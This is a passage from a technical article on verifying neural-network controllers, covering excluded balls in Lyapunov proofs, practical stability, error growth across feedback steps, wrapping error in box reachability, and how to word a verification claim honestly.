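The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does so to avoid arithmetic underflow, where numbers become too small for the computer to represent. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* describes a search that discards a box if its farthest corner lies inside the ball and keeps it on the list if any part extends outside.

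A smaller ball gives a stronger claim but requires a longer proof. Near the resting point, h typically grows like the square of the distance from it. With a first-order bound that has a fixed prefactor, such as one global Lipschitz constant, the integral estimate for the number of boxes then grows like (1/r)ⁿ for a ball of radius r and n state variables. Halving r multiplies the estimate by 4 for a pendulum with two state variables and by 256 for a robot arm with eight. With second-order bounds, the estimate grows only like log(1/r).

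#### What the proof still gives

Suppose that a verifier has shown that V falls everywhere outside the ball, on a region that contains the set {V ≤ c}, and that V is never negative. In continuous time:

1. A state that starts in {V ≤ c} can't leave this set, because V falls on its edge.
2. The verifier's bounds give a smallest rate γ > 0 at which V falls outside the ball. Since V can't fall below 0, the state reaches the ball within a time of c/γ.
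3. Inside the ball nothing is known, and the state may leave again. When it does, V is at most b, the largest value of V on the ball, and it starts to fall. From then on the state stays in {V ≤ b}.

This last set can be much larger than the ball. For V = x₁² + 100x₂² and a ball of radius 0.01, b is 0.01, and {V ≤ b} reaches out to x₁ = 0.1. In general, if V lies between a‖x‖² and A‖x‖², the state stays within √(A/a) times the radius. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses a network design called PLNet that guarantees such bounds on V by construction. It treats discrete-time systems, where a single step can carry the state out of the ball. If a step can multiply the state's distance from rest by up to s > 1, the limit becomes s√(A/a) times the radius.

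Control theorists call this kind of result practical stability. Ledesma Martin and Pauli say that excluding a neighbourhood of the resting point can provide practical stability under suitable conditions, but doesn't establish asymptotic stability, which includes convergence to the resting point. Their proposition about regions of attraction, the sets of starting states that converge, assumes that V falls everywhere except at the resting point, so it doesn't apply as it stands to a network verified with a hole. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) includes a similar weakened notion, ε-stability, in a general logic of stability proofs.

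Verification can miss a real defect inside the hole. For example, in the system with velocity 0.0001x − x³, the function V = x² falls wherever |x| > 0.01, so verification succeeds outside a ball of radius 0.02. But the resting point is unstable, and a state that starts near it drifts to 0.01 or −0.01 and stays there. An offset of one centimetre may not matter for a hovering drone, but the claim that it converges to the target would be false.

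#### Closing the hole

A separate argument can cover the ball, because h shrinks predictably there. If h(x) ≥ q‖x‖² − c‖x‖³ near the resting point, with q and c positive, then h is positive at every distance between 0 and q/c. For velocity −x + 5x² and V = x², h is 2x² − 10x³, so the argument covers every x within 0.2 of the resting point. If the excluded ball is smaller than this neighbourhood, the verifier only has to handle points outside the ball.

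*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) combines a bound of this type near the origin with dReal or α,β-CROWN on the outer shell to prove convergence to the origin from the whole certified set. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* uses a condition on second derivatives at the origin. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) expands the network around the origin to find a neighbourhood where V strictly decreases, then verifies elsewhere.

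Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, define V as the sigmoid of a network, so V need not be 0 at the resting point, and violations nearby are unavoidable. They exclude a set {V ≤ c₁} instead of a ball and check the band where V lies between c₁ and a larger value. In continuous time, a state that enters the excluded set can't leave it, because V is decreasing at its boundary. This removes the factor √(A/a) but doesn't prove convergence to the resting point.

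### Tolerances in a feedback loop

A controller acts repeatedly, so an error in one step changes the starting point of the next. Let e be the largest new error in the state per step, and let Γ be the largest factor by which one step of the whole system can magnify a difference between two states. After T steps the error is at most

e·(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(T−1)).

This is the same sum as for errors passing through the layers of a network. With e = 0.001, it gives the following limits.

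| Γ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0065 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.16 |

Old errors decay in a stable loop, so the total error levels off. In an expanding loop they grow, so a tolerance that looks negligible for one step can dominate the result after fifty.

These limits matter for bounded model checking, an application Gao and colleagues discuss. The solver receives one copy of the system's equations for each step and looks for a run that ends in an unsafe state. "Unsat" proves that no run of that length ends in one. "δ-sat" allows the run to jump by up to δ at every step, so for Γ = 1.1 and δ = 0.001 the reported run may end more than 1 unit from any real run.

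Errors needn't accumulate if the user can find an invariant, meaning a set of states that the system never leaves and that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones. Proving that one step from any state in the set ends in the set then covers any number of steps. Gao and colleagues run the solver on the negation of these conditions, so "unsat" confirms the invariant exactly.

This argument fails if the proof has a tolerance. If the proof shows only that the next state lies within ε of the set, the system may be outside the set after one step, and the proof does not cover what happens from there. The remedy is again to prove the strengthened property, that the next state lies at least ε inside the set, with a solver tolerance below ε.

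#### Boxes that grow with time

Many tools compute a region that contains every reachable state at each step. Tools that use boxes for these regions can lose a lot of precision even with no tolerance. Suppose each step rotates the state by 10 degrees around a fixed point. Each new square box must be about 1.16 times as wide as the last to enclose the rotated square. After 36 steps the states are back where they began, but the box is about 200 times as wide as at the start.

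Akinwande and colleagues call this wrapping error and think it probably explains why their tool, CLIPPER, was slower than a competitor, CORA, on benchmarks whose motion rotates the state. When boxes are too loose, CLIPPER can carry bounds that are linear in the starting state across several steps, which keeps the correlations that boxes discard. It certified six of the eight benchmark problems whose requirements appear to hold. Its results on the other two, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, were inconclusive, which doesn't imply that either system is unsafe.

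These certificates cover a discretised system. Akinwande and colleagues replace the continuous motion with forward Euler steps, which assume that the velocity stays constant during each step. They check the unsafe region only at the steps. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second with steps of 0.1 seconds travels a metre between checks, so it could pass through a thin obstacle undetected.

Verisig avoids this gap. The sigmoid satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so Ivanov and colleagues can rewrite the controller as differential equations and analyse it together with the continuous motion of the system it controls. They used this method to verify that a quadrotor with a neural controller reaches its goal without hitting obstacles. That proof also applies only to their equations for the quadrotor.

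### How to word a claim

An honest claim names the network, the domain, the requirement and the place where any tolerance entered. For the running example at m = 0.1, it could read:

> For every real number x in [−1, 2], this network satisfies h(x) > 0. The proof used interval arithmetic with outward rounding and no tolerance, and it found a positive lower bound on h for each of 15 boxes that cover the domain.

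At m = 0, after nine rounds, the search supports only this:

> The property is undecided. The minimum of h on [−1, 2] lies between −0.0074 and 0.000002.

For a Lyapunov function with an excluded ball of radius 0.01 and A/a = 100, in continuous time:

In the model, every trajectory that starts where V ≤ c reaches the ball of radius 0.01 and then stays within 0.1 of the resting point. Convergence to the resting point is unproved.

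The phrase "every real number" matters because the deployed network rounds, so a proof over the real numbers may not hold for it. If the verifier also covered the deployed arithmetic, the claim should name the precision and the hardware.

Even a careful claim doesn't cover inputs outside the domain, such as a photograph that differs from the original by a rotation instead of small pixel changes. Any mistake in h also carries over to the claim. If h compares the scores with the network's own prediction instead of the true label, the proof shows only that the prediction stays the same, and that prediction may be wrong.
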